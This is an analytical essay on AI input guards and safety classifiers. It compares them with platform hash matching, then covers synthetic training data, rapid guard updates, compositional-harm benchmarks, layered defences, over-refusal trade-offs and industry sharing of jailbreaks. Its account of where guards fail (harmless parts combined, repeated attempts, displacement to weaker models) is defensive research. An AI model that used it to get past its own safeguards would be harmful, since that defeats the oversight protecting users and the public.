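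### Preparing for events with few examples

Facebook had too little footage of real shootings to train the classifiers that failed to detect the Christchurch broadcast. AI input guards have an advantage because their developers usually start with a general-purpose model already trained on a wide range of images and text. One such model, MiMo-V2.5, did better in *Omni-UBench* than the purpose-built guards. But rare kinds of harm are still a problem, partly because of how researchers collect training data.

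Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that existing safety datasets contain almost no videos whose harm lies in the combination of their parts. Researchers find videos for these datasets with keyword searches and classifiers that look at single frames, and both methods miss such videos. A guard trained on these datasets will tend to miss them too.

AI models made the missing videos. One wrote a scenario, a second confirmed that each part was harmless alone, and a third confirmed that the whole was harmful. Others turned the scenario into a video and explained the harm in writing. The same process produced harmless videos on the same sensitive subjects, so that a model could not succeed by reacting to the subject alone. People checked every video and removed nearly 5 per cent, which left 9,725. Training on these videos raised detection by more than 60 percentage points on the strongest models,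 with no loss on harmless videos.

That is a very large gain, but the training and test videos presumably came from the same process, so a model may learn patterns specific to the generator along with the idea. The researchers also collected 178 harmful videos of this kind from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram and showed that untrained models miss those too. Real videos like these are a better test of whether synthetic training has worked.

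Extra training examples help less when the harm depends on knowledge from outside the video. Wu and colleagues trained a small model on 965 of their videos. Its accuracy on questions about visible or audible evidence rose from 73 to 94 per cent, close to the best commercial models. Its accuracy on questions that required cultural, historical or social background rose from 48 to 65 per cent, while trained people scored 96. Letting the model look up background when it needed it, along with some other changes, raised the second score to 70 per cent. However, that background came from the benchmark's own training material, which is much tidier than the internet.

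Remakes of attack videos in games pose the same problem. The operator has to give the guard information about the attack, for instance by describing it in the written policy, and accept that the guard will wrongly flag some ordinary players until the description is precise enough.

The shortage of examples is less serious for most subjects than it was for Facebook in 2019, but it remains serious for new child abuse imagery, where the law prohibits the usual ways of making and sharing training data. For other subjects, a builder with only 50 real examples should probably keep all of them for testing and train on synthetic ones. Even then, if the guard catches 45 of the 50, its true recall could be anywhere from about 78 to 97 per cent. Human checking is likely to be a large part of the cost, since reviewing 10,000 short clips at a minute each takes about 170 hours.

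### Updating the guard after the first miss

Facebook could block further copies of a new variant of the Christchurch video as soon as it had added that variant's fingerprint. But unless an AI input guard can follow a rewritten policy, its developers usually have to retrain it and check that it hasn't become worse at something else.

The best account of updating a guard quickly comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a text guard to businesses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has handled most of the guard's updates since April 2026. Sangfor's staff used to collect and label examples of each new threat by hand, retrain the guard, study its errors and repeat. This took 40 to 90 hours per threat, and they handled three or four threats a month. The new system takes 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours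 of human work.

An update starts with at least 30 examples of something the guard got wrong. Some come from customers or from staff who look for weaknesses. The system also searches for unfamiliar subjects in the traffic by turning each conversation x into an embedding φ(x) and calculating a novelty score:

s(x) = the average of 1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)) over the ten nearest training examples x′

The cosine is close to 1 when two conversations are about similar things, so a high score means that the guard's training data contains nothing much like x. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99 per cent of the training examples and groups similar ones together. Once a group has 30 members, a person decides whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

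Other AI models then expand the 30 examples into about 4,000, half of them harmless. For a new subject such as gambling, the harmless half covers the same subject, with examples such as requests for help to quit gambling, so the guard can't simply learn to block the topic. The system runs the current guard eight times on each example. It keeps every example that the guard gets wrong or is unsure about in any run, and only some of the easy ones. This usually leaves 50 to 70 per cent of the batch.

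Finally, the system trains a fresh guard on all the material kept so far. It releases the new version only if F1 is at least 0.95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 0.05 on any earlier threat. Otherwise, it tries a corrective round of training or generates new examples. After a second failure, a person takes over.

Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception involved a language in which the example-writing models were weak. Ming and colleagues give detailed results for six threats, three of them new subjects and three of them new ways of disguising a familiar request. The last column shows AdaptiveGuard, an earlier guard that also updates itself:

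| New threat | Original guard (F1) | After six updates (F1) | AdaptiveGuard (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about territory | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| False advice that could injure someone | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Three kinds of disguise, average | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

As well as missing some misuse, the original guard flagged 67 per cent of the harmless examples in one unfamiliar style of request, and the update reduced this to under 2 per cent. Fast updates can therefore help ordinary users as well as stop misuse. The update also preserved the guard's earlier training, as its average F1 on six general tests went from 0.85 to 0.87.

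AdaptiveGuard is faster once it has noticed a problem. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that it adapted to new kinds of attack in 2 to 38 small training steps, with a median of 2. But it learns only from requests that its detector flags as unusual. False claims about territory look like ordinary text, so in the test by Ming and colleagues the detector never flagged them and the guard never learned. Noticing the first missed attack can evidently be harder than retraining the guard.

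Researchers disagree about how involved people should be in updating a guard. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which follows 3,900 attempts to get around safeguards as they appeared during 2023, proposes retraining a detector on its own labels because human labels are expensive. But if the detector misclassifies a new threat as harmless, it will be retrained on that mistake. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that searches for new public datasets weekly or monthly, chooses among them partly by popularity, and adds their contents to its stored knowledge without human help. Ming and colleagues kept a person at the start of each update because otherwise somebody could feed the system misleading examples. This protection seems worth the two hours of work it takes per threat.

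AI input guards also need fast updates, but they can't match the platforms' speed. Sixteen hours is slow compared with adding a hash, and it doesn't include the time before staff begin confirming the threat. After an attack like Christchurch, most of the uploads could happen within the first 16 hours. Sangfor's guard also handles only text, in single requests or exchanges. Generating and checking 4,000 videos would take much longer than writing 4,000 short conversations.

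A builder can use hash matching to block the known file and its close copies within minutes. If the guard follows a written policy, the builder can add a paragraph to it the same day. Retraining can then cover cases that both of these miss. Retraining a small guard costs little in computing. Sangfor's basic update uses eight processors for six hours, or 48 processor-hours, which would cost about $150 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. Keeping trained people available to confirm threats at any hour will cost far more.

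### Where blocked users go

After the Buffalo shooting, users got around file matching on Facebook by linking to copies on smaller sites. If an AI service refuses a request, the user can likewise try a service with weaker checks or download an open model and run it on their own computer.

The clearest recent evidence comes from hacking, where Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), NCSC officials wrote that attackers combine automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. Sophisticated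 control software can make even easily available open models, such as DeepSeek's, effective for hacking. Loui said "the safeguards are easy to overcome" on the older models these groups use.

This shows that weaker services are good enough for many attackers, but it doesn't show that attackers chose them because other services were stricter. They may have chosen open models mainly because the models are cheap. Measuring displacement would require tracking what people do after a refusal, which a company normally can't see.

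How much a guard helps also depends on the attacker's task. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC said the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new abilities. An attacker loses little by moving to a weaker model when the task is easy. When only the best models can do the task, a guard on one of them may still delay misuse until an open model catches up. Describing what a picture or video shows is among the easier tasks, and many of the open guards were themselves built from freely available models that can do it.

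Resold access is less of a problem for the guard than an open model, because the company's checks may still run on every request. But reselling undermines account-level review, since one account may mix the requests of many customers, and banning it removes only one of the reseller's accounts. A company can look for accounts with unusually varied or constant traffic and ask for proof of identity before giving heavy users access. These measures will inconvenience some legitimate businesses that also send requests for many customers.

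The situation broadly resembles that of the platforms, but open models are harder to control than small file hosts. Police or a regulator can ask a file host to remove a video, but nobody can recall a model from the computers of people who have downloaded it. Companies that host open models for customers can, however, run a guard on every request, and one of them, fal, has already tried OpenAI's child-safety classifier. A host that runs a guard pays for the extra computation and may lose customers to hosts that don't.

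Displacement is a poor reason to drop a guard altogether. Most of the copies that Squire found in the first days after attacks were simple reposts, which suggests that many people do whatever is easiest, so some of the people a chatbot refuses will presumably give up. But displacement does affect where a strict threshold is worth the false refusals it causes. If a small open model answers a borderline question about a photograph just as well, blocking the question inconveniences honest users and only briefly delays anyone else. A company could reasonably be more lenient with such questions and keep its strictest settings for requests where its own model would add real capability. Known child abuse imagery is an exception, because a match can also lead to a report that helps the police find a victim.

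## Where does the comparison break down?

OpenAI wrote in its letter to a US senator that it "is not a social media platform" and that developers of generative AI have their own tools against abusive content. The six lessons treat an input guard much like a platform's upload check. In some ways a guard's job is harder than Facebook's was in 2019, but AI companies have options that Facebook lacked.

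### Copies and consequences

A hash match shows whether one file is a copy of another, which a person with both files can nearly always check. A guard has to estimate whether answering a request would do harm, often with no earlier item to compare it with. A photo of a bruised arm is harmless with a question about seeing a doctor, but much more worrying with a question about hiding the bruise from a teacher. The photo's hash is the same in both requests.

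People also disagree more about whether content is harmful than about whether it is a copy. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 1.5 million examples for training guards to classify the picture, the request and the answer separately. They ran three existing guards on the requests and answers, and their verdicts often differed. The researchers then sorted the combinations of verdicts into five levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe.

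When people compared examples from neighbouring levels, they judged the higher-level one riskier 62 per cent of the time, called a tie 22 per cent of the time and reversed the order the other 16 per cent. When the levels were at least two steps apart, they still reversed the order about 6 per cent of the time. Some of these reversals may be errors in the guards' verdicts, but others probably reflect differences of opinion about what is dangerous.

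Hash matching is less useful against AI-generated material because a generator can make new pictures instead of copies. Suppose 1,000 banned pictures are each uploaded 1,000 times. Hash matching could in principle stop all but the first upload of each, or 999,000 of the million uploads. If a generator instead produces a million different pictures and each is uploaded once, hash matching stops none of them.

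Once someone has identified a generated picture, it becomes known content like any other. According to OpenAI's developer guidance, NCMEC, the American reporting centre, offers a list of AI-generated abuse imagery. New pictures need a classifier. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's latest is the first widely available classifier with a separate signal for whether an abuse image may be AI-generated. That signal presumably helps investigators identify pictures of real children who may still be in danger.

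ROOST, which makes free safety software, has added the classifier to its review tool, Coop, alongside hash matching. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), organisations get access only if they can review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. This condition is sensible because a classifier's flag is an estimate that somebody needs to check, unlike a match with a carefully checked hash list, which is strong evidence on its own.

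Hash matching is still useful in AI services, and most of Anthropic's recent reports to NCMEC came from it. But abuse imagery is unusual because it is harmful whatever the user asks about it. For most other uploads, finding an earlier copy would be little help in deciding whether to allow the request.

### Who has to be able to read the file

An altered attack video is worth sharing only if people can still follow it. That limits how far anyone will change a copy. It also gives hash designers a goal, which Ofcom describes as approximating the similarity that people perceive. A perfect hash would therefore tolerate the same changes that a viewer does.

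A person may never see an upload to an AI service, so it only has to be legible to the main model. Models don't read pictures quite as people do, and they can pick up statistical patterns that a person would never notice. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give a harmless example in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. They examined five public collections of safe and unsafe test requests with a simple program that used only colour statistics from each picture and had no information about what the picture showed. In one collection, the program ranked every unsafe example above every safe one. In two others, it ranked a randomly chosen unsafe example above a safe one 99 and 89 per cent of the time.

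The range of inputs a guard has to cover depends on the main model's abilities. If a company switches to a main model that reads fainter detail, the old guard may be too weak, so the company should repeat its guard tests with every new model. A platform moderating content for human viewers doesn't have this problem, because their eyesight doesn't improve from one year to the next.

Human review may also be less useful for AI input guards. A moderator can recognize the attack in a filmed copy of an attack video, but may not see why an unusual upload made the model respond as it did.

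Harmful output, unlike harmful input, normally has to be readable or visible to the person who asked for it, so an output check mostly deals with material meant for people. This is a good argument for checking outputs as well as inputs, though it is weaker for AI agents, whose output may be a command to another program. In ordinary use, the difference between content moderation and input guards is probably small, since nearly everyone who sends a chatbot a picture can see what is in it.

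### Harmless parts that are harmful together

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a rooftop with the remark "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Neither is alarming alone, but together they suggest that somebody may be thinking about suicide. Hash matching can't detect this, and neither can two guards that judge the picture and the sentence separately.

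Researchers at Apple built a benchmark of 8,187 pairs of pictures and text. They used an AI model to generate subjects, found real photographs of them by searching, and used a model to write a request for each photograph. Three people then labelled the picture alone, the text alone and the two together as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content touches on a harmful subject for an acceptable reason, such as education, and a model should answer it with some care. Three labels for each of three judgements make 27 possible combinations, 17 of which occurred.

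When the picture, the text and the combination were all unsafe, models chose the right label about 90 per cent of the time. When a safe picture and safe text made an unsafe combination, they were right only 20 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among three labels. In 34 per cent of all errors on combinations, the model had labelled both parts correctly. The models also often called a harmless combination unsafe because one part of it was.

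The scoring was strict, since a model that called an unsafe pair borderline got no credit. With safe and borderline merged into one label, the best of the 17 models reached an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.91 for people. The human score is slightly too high because each person's labels were compared with a majority vote that included their own. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

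Some of the weaker models did better when asked to assess the picture, then the text, then the two together. GPT-4o's F1 on the three labels rose from 0.46 to 0.54, but the stronger models' scores barely changed.

Many older benchmarks would have missed this weakness. *CSR-Bench* (2026), another test built from parts that are each low-risk, notes that earlier ones often used requests whose picture or text was unsafe on its own, so a model could respond correctly without combining the two. Zhang and colleagues found such shortcuts in all five collections they examined. They also paired harmful and harmless requests with the same photographs and replaced each photograph with a plain grey rectangle. A probe reading a model's internal activity still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 96 per cent of the time, because the wording showed which was harmful.

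Shortcuts like these raise scores, so they can't explain the low scores in *VLSU*. But a high score on a benchmark that allows such shortcuts is poor evidence that a guard combines text and visual information.

The researchers built groups of four requests to rule out shortcuts. Each group has a safe scene and a hazardous one, and each scene comes with a request to describe it and a request to act on it. Only acting on the hazardous scene is unsafe. A guard that ignores the text can't tell apart the two requests about the hazardous scene, and one that ignores the picture can't tell apart the two requests to act, so either guard can identify the unsafe request in at most half of the groups. Probes on two fairly small open models identified the unsafe request in 96 and 93 per cent of groups.

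These models evidently contained the necessary information. This suggests that some of the failures in *VLSU* come from poor use of information the model already has, although the two studies tested different models on different requests. A probe also adds little delay. In one test it added 0.36 per cent to the time the model took to read a request. But when the researchers trained probes on one public benchmark and tested them on another, the probes ranked unsafe requests above safe ones only 48 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

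*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) also reports that training on labelled examples greatly improves detection of the kind of combined harm in the training data but carries over poorly to other kinds. Rewarding a model for naming the evidence in the picture and in the text, and for explaining how the two fit together, helped in 81 per cent of the transfer tests, but the average gain in those tests was only 2.5 points of F1.

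Combinations of several pictures are harder still. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) describes a guard trained to judge them that still produces both false alarms and misses. It sometimes linked innocent pictures into a story about illicit trade or hidden explosives. In other cases it treated a real warning sign as harmless, for instance by mistaking pills and a digital scale for the packaging of sweets.

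Platforms face a version of this problem with memes, where an ordinary photograph and an ordinary caption can combine into an insult. But a meme circulates as one file, which a platform can hash once somebody has reported it, whereas chatbot users make new combinations all the time. These benchmarks don't measure how often harmful combinations occur in real traffic, so they can't show how much harm guards miss in this way.

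### When one answer is enough

Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies of the Christchurch attack video at upload in the first day, about 80 per cent of the copies it found. Rosen emphasised that nobody saw the blocked copies on Facebook's services. The harm from an attack video grows with the number of people who see it, so blocking most copies prevents much of the harm even if some get through.

Now suppose that one dangerous answer from an AI model is the whole harm. If a guard catches a share c of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

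1 − cⁿ

With an 80 per cent catch rate and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.

| Share caught | One attempt | Ten attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

On this assumption, a catch rate that was very useful against a viral video would be almost worthless against a persistent person.

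Real attempts aren't independent, though. Facebook's misses were concentrated among variants that its database didn't yet cover. Likewise, a guard that gives consistent verdicts will either always block a given request or never block it.

Suppose a guard catches 99 per cent of attempts at one kind of request and 61 per cent at another, and people try both kinds equally often. The average is 80 per cent. Someone who makes ten attempts at the first kind has about a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one through, while someone who makes ten at the second has a 99 per cent chance. The average of those chances is about 54 per cent, compared with 89 per cent if the guard caught 80 per cent of both kinds. But neither average shows how little the guard protects against repeated attempts at the second kind. People can also learn from refusals, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed,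 so the 89 per cent could be too high or too low.

Action against accounts lowers the chance of success by limiting the number of attempts. If the company closes an account after the third blocked attempt, someone fails completely only if the guard blocks their first three attempts. The chance of that is 0.8³, or 51 per cent, so the chance of at least one success falls from 89 to 49 per cent. A second account raises it to 74 per cent. How much closing accounts helps therefore depends largely on how hard it is to open a new one.

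It also depends on telling users apart. Many people reach a model through another company's app, and the model's developer may see all of them as one customer. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* covers stable identifiers, hashed to protect privacy, that let a company trace misuse to a single end user. Without identifiers like these, the developer may be able to stop one person only by cutting off the whole app.

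Closing accounts after a few flags can hurt innocent people. If a guard wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless requests, someone who sends 100 of them has about a one in three chance of getting at least three flags. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is less than one in 6,000. Wrong flags also cluster on certain users, so a nurse who regularly asks about injuries would run a much higher risk than these figures suggest. OpenAI's 24-hour pause for people who look for abuse material is easier to defend than an immediate ban, because a user flagged by mistake loses a day of access.

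The assumption that one answer does all the harm is also too pessimistic for much misuse. If someone needs ten different harmful answers and the guard misses one attempt in five, getting them all would take about 50 attempts, of which the guard would catch 40. If accounts close at the third catch, each would yield 0.75 answers on average, so the person would need about 13 accounts. An 80 per cent guard could be quite useful against such a project, even though it protects poorly against a single dangerous answer.

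Platforms cannot always tolerate a few misses either. The Buffalo footage reached millions of people, although hardly anyone had watched it live. A victim of intimate image abuse may suffer most of the harm from a single copy that an employer sees.

### Layers that platforms did not have

Besides controlling what the main model receives, an AI company can check the whole conversation and the model's answer, and the model itself can refuse. A video platform could also read captions and look at an account's history, but it has no equivalent of the model's refusal.

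The most detailed public figures on how these layers work together come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce banned pictures and ran them through the complete system, which checks the request, any uploaded pictures, the two in combination, and the finished picture. These are the results for one of the two models in the release:

| Subject of the prompts | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
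|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

Over three quarters of these hostile prompts led to a safe picture, so the image model itself prevented most of the possible harm. The checks blocked about 95 per cent of the remaining prompts. That figure probably overstates how well they recognise unsafe pictures, because OpenAI counts every blocked prompt as a prevented unsafe picture, and some of those prompts might have led to a safe one.

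How much protection comes from the image model and how much from the checks varies a lot by subject. For sexual content, the image model rarely produced a safe picture, so the checks provided nearly all the protection. For wrongdoing, the checks blocked only about 78 per cent of what remained. A company that measured only the overall result could remove a layer that seemed to add little and lose most of its protection on one subject.

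OpenAI warns that the prompts were deliberately difficult and don't resemble normal traffic. Some groups of prompts were also small. No unsafe pictures got through on extremism, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 7 per cent. If the overall rate of 1.09 per cent applied independently to each attempt, ten attempts would have about a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one unsafe picture.

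OpenAI tested the image generator it released with GPT-4o in 2025 both with and without refusals by the chat model. With only the checks on prompts and pictures, 4.5 per cent of adversarial conversations produced something that broke the rules. Adding the chat model's refusals cut this by about a third, to 2.9 per cent, but more than doubled the share of acceptable requests that the system refused, from 5.9 to 14.4 per cent. That increase is a serious drawback for an ordinary drawing tool.

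Palaskar and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they changed a model's instructions. When told to put harmlessness first, Gemini 1.5 refused 91 per cent of unsafe requests but also 62 per cent of borderline ones that it should have answered. When told to be helpful, it refused 54 per cent of the unsafe requests and 10 per cent of the borderline ones. Changing the instruction worked much like moving a threshold. But with one open model, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, the instruction to be helpful led the model to refuse more safe requests and fewer unsafe ones.

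Output checks can be less accurate on answers about pictures than on text conversations. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) introduces small guards that judge a model's answers, and reports that the better one averaged 78.6 out of 100 on text conversations but 72.2 on answers about pictures. An older guard, Llama Guard 3 Vision, scored 59.3 and 41.4. An output check can't judge an answer such as "yes, mix those two" without also seeing the uploaded picture. Checking generated video requires even more material. For its Sora 2 video generator, OpenAI described checking the prompt, frames from the finished video, a transcript of its sound and a written description of the scene.

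With several layers in place, it is hard to tell which one is working. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that a guard was responsible for anywhere from 0 to 99 per cent of the refusals credited to it, across settings that would look identical in a results table. A company should count the guard's blocks separately from the model's refusals before replacing either. If the model was responsible for nearly all the refusals, replacing it with one that refuses less could leave the service with much weaker protection than its old test results suggest.

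### The privacy objection

Reading a whole conversation is much more intrusive than checking an upload's hash, which reveals very little about a user unless the file matches. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, often in more detail than they would put in a post. For biological risks, OpenAI's system card describes AI models and human reviewers monitoring conversations for misuse, with suspensions in some cases where they detect a continuing pattern. It gives no figure for how much this review adds to the automatic checks, so an outsider can't weigh the benefit against the intrusion.

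A user may accept that a program reads a question but still object to a stranger reading it. That objection can remain even if the company explains that its model has to process the conversation to answer and that software does most of the reviewing. If a service has ten million harmless conversations a day and wrongly sends one in 1,000 to human reviewers, they will read 10,000 of them every day. Some users may then avoid asking about a bruise, and they may be the people who most need an answer.

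The objection is strongest against long-term records, which account-level review needs to find patterns over weeks. A company could limit the intrusion by showing reviewers only the flagged part of a conversation and deleting the rest early. It could also keep a count of flags without the text, but then nobody could later check whether the flags were right. GIFCT's members have the same problem with hashes whose originals they have deleted. Removing the text also may not take the record outside privacy law. Ofcom notes that even a hash of personal data can count as personal data, which affects how a company may store and share it.

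## Can AI companies share signs of misuse as platforms share hashes?

Some AI companies already belong to GIFCT, the body through which platforms share hashes of terrorist content. Anthropic joined in 2025, and GIFCT lists five of its 39 members as AI services. Those five may well include general technology companies such as Google or Microsoft, because GIFCT lists many members under several headings (the counts for all headings add up to 82).

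GIFCT's 2025 list of members that use the hash database or are connecting to it includes neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. An AI company could check uploads against the database, but it would have trouble interpreting a match. Someone who uploads an Islamic State poster to a chatbot may want help improving it, or may be a moderator who needs it translated. Hashes also don't help when the misuse consists of typed questions, because there is no file to match. AI companies would then have to share some description of the misuse.

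### GIFCT's working group on AI

Saltman and Gilmour (2025), who both work for GIFCT, recommended in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies share the safety techniques that work against violent groups and agree on common categories of misuse. They hoped smaller developers could then adopt proven methods at a lower cost. They also wanted research comparing the harm groups do with AI to the harm from similar activity using other tools. The results would help companies decide which warnings are worth passing on.

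GIFCT (2025), a working group report published in December, lists nine kinds of misuse under the headings of mobilisation, radicalisation and recruitment, and rates each for likelihood and impact. It rates help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks as less likely than help with ordinary attack planning, but more harmful. The ratings come from expert judgement and known cases, so they are a reasonable guide to what companies should look for but don't show how often each kind occurs.

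The group warned that early signs of misuse often look harmless on their own, and that start-ups with few staff are especially likely to miss them. It also listed the drawbacks of cooperation: cost, legal and privacy constraints, and low participation by start-ups. Because few start-ups take part, shared warnings may not reach many of the companies that most need them.

GIFCT's near-term plan was a knowledge hub where members could exchange threat indicators and build test scenarios together, so that different developers' results would be comparable. In the longer term, it hoped to trace how people move between platforms without identifying them. Part of the hub may already exist. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) describes a new members' portal with briefings, guidebooks and a wiki about attacks and attackers. But the three working group themes that GIFCT (2026) announced for this year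 are cross-platform signals, gaming and youth, and terrorist financing, not AI.

### What AI developers already exchange

The Frontier Model Forum runs the nearest equivalent to hash sharing for AI misuse. It is an industry body whose members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as known attackers and their methods, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The weaknesses include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

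Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used the agreement to write guidance and build test sets for questions about biology and hacking that could serve good or bad purposes. The forum plans to try sharing information with other leading AI developers, and to pass on tools that are too sensitive to publish.

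Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all connected with safety and security. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives examples, including improving detection systems and creating training data to fix a known safety gap. The forum kept the scope narrow so that specialists would get information they could act on, but this narrow scope leaves out a lot of ordinary misuse. For example, a request to a chatbot to translate a recruitment leaflet probably falls outside the agreement unless it also involves a jailbreak.

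The forum calls its first-year results promising and says sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies. It gives no figures for how much they shared or how much misuse the sharing stopped. GIFCT's published totals are hard to interpret, but they show how the database is growing.

The forum also wants to keep information sharing separate from mandatory incident reports to governments, because companies would share less if taking part exposed them to new reporting duties. The reasoning is plausible, but with this separation a company's competitors could learn about a problem before a regulator does.

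Commercial interests may make sharing easier. *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary that relies on Bloomberg's reporting, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were using the forum to share information about terms-of-service violations and ways to detect attempts to copy their models. If that account is right, competitors can exchange quite sensitive information when all of them stand to lose money. They may be less willing to do so when the harm falls on others.

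Child-safety programmes have gone further in some respects. OpenAI has a seat on the board of the Tech Coalition, and the image-generation company Stability AI and the chipmaker NVIDIA joined in 2025. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* describes a template for reporting AI-generated abuse imagery to NCMEC, including details such as the prompts and outputs. A second template covers imagery that a model produces during a developer's own safety tests. Investigators can see from it that the case has no typical suspect or victim, which should save them some time. Companies send these reports to NCMEC, not to each other, but the templates standardise how they describe AI misuse.

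Lantern, the coalition's programme for sharing information about accounts, is bigger. In 2025, 31 companies shared nearly a million signals, which contributed to action against 31,504 accounts. In one case, the payments company Block used signals Meta had shared from an investigation to find 18 accounts connected with suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. The signals helped Block even though a payment app and a social network hold very different data about a person, so an AI company could presumably use such leads too. The coalition's annual report does not say whether any AI specialists take part in Lantern.

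### Heath's proposal for a misuse pipeline

Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, argues that GIFCT's database records content but "not model misuse signatures", patterns that show somebody is using a model for terrorism. He proposes a threat-intelligence pipeline, possibly within GIFCT, covering jailbreaks, patterns of misuse and ways to trace AI-generated media. Platforms, AI developers and governments would submit findings, analysts would check them, and participants would receive the results. Industries such as banking share warnings about cyberattacks in a similar way.

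He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't treat terrorism as a separate risk in their frameworks for severe dangers, although OpenAI's does mention terrorists in connection with weapons of mass destruction. He acknowledges that some scholars consider terrorists' use of AI experimental and the danger overstated. If they are right, much of the information passed through the pipeline would be about requests that a search engine could have answered.

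Heath consults for OpenAI and Anthropic as a red teamer, someone who tests a system by trying to misuse it. He also runs a start-up that turns such tests into governance advice, and his other recommendations include regular red teaming by terrorism specialists. His article appeared on the website of GIFCT's research network, and his plan would give GIFCT a larger role. These interests are a reason for some caution about the plan, but his description of the database is accurate.

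The gap is smaller than he suggests, because six of the largest developers already exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, which he doesn't discuss. But there seems to be no channel for smaller AI companies, or for terrorist misuse that falls short of a catastrophe.

Others have proposed their own channels. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*) that important information is scattered among intelligence agencies, technology companies and researchers. In War on the Rocks, she argued for a centre to bring it together. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports plans for an exchange for information about threats involving AI agents. If all of these go ahead, a start-up with one safety employee could have to deal with four bodies, including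 the Frontier Model Forum.

### Why misuse is harder to share than a hash

A company that receives the hash of an attack video can recognise copies without seeing the video itself. Jailbreaks have no equivalent. If a description of a jailbreak is precise enough for another company to test its model, an attacker could often use it too. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each company had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the material in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 per cent among the Frontier Model Forum's six members and 32 per cent among the 39 that GIFCT had at the end of 2025. A scheme open to small developers, who need it most, would therefore have to share less detail.

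Sharing misuse patterns can also compromise privacy, because the patterns come from what people typed. Removing names may not be enough if people mentioned their town, employer or illness. Hashing their contact details doesn't solve this either. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that hashes a billion a second could find the number behind an ordinary hash within ten seconds. Adding a secret key to the hash helps, but then everyone comparing hashes needs the key or a trusted intermediary.

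A company could instead share a summary based on many accounts. Suppose it reports that several people planning violence asked about a public building's entrances, opening hours and guards. This reveals little about any one user, but tourists, architects and wheelchair users may ask the same questions. If one in 10,000 conversations fits the description, a service with ten million conversations a day gets 1,000 matches. If ten of those are dangerous, 99 per cent of the matches are false alarms. When there are other signs of trouble, the summary could help reviewers decide what to look at first, but it would be a bad rule for blocking people.

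Finally, a jailbreak that works against one model may not work against another. Two companies with the same hash function get the same hash from the same file, but a jailbreak may depend on how a particular developer trained its model. Sharing embeddings has a similar problem, since one guard's embeddings can't be compared with those of a different guard.

The Tech Coalition faced a similar problem with incompatible video hashes. It responded by creating hashes of NCMEC's existing videos in the formats that different companies use, and in 2025 the project hashed 435,000 videos. A trusted organisation could similarly keep a confidential collection of misuse examples and run each member's guard on it. The member would learn which kinds of request its guard had missed, but would not receive the whole collection. Companies would have to give the organisation access to their guards, which some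 would no doubt resist.

### What companies could share instead

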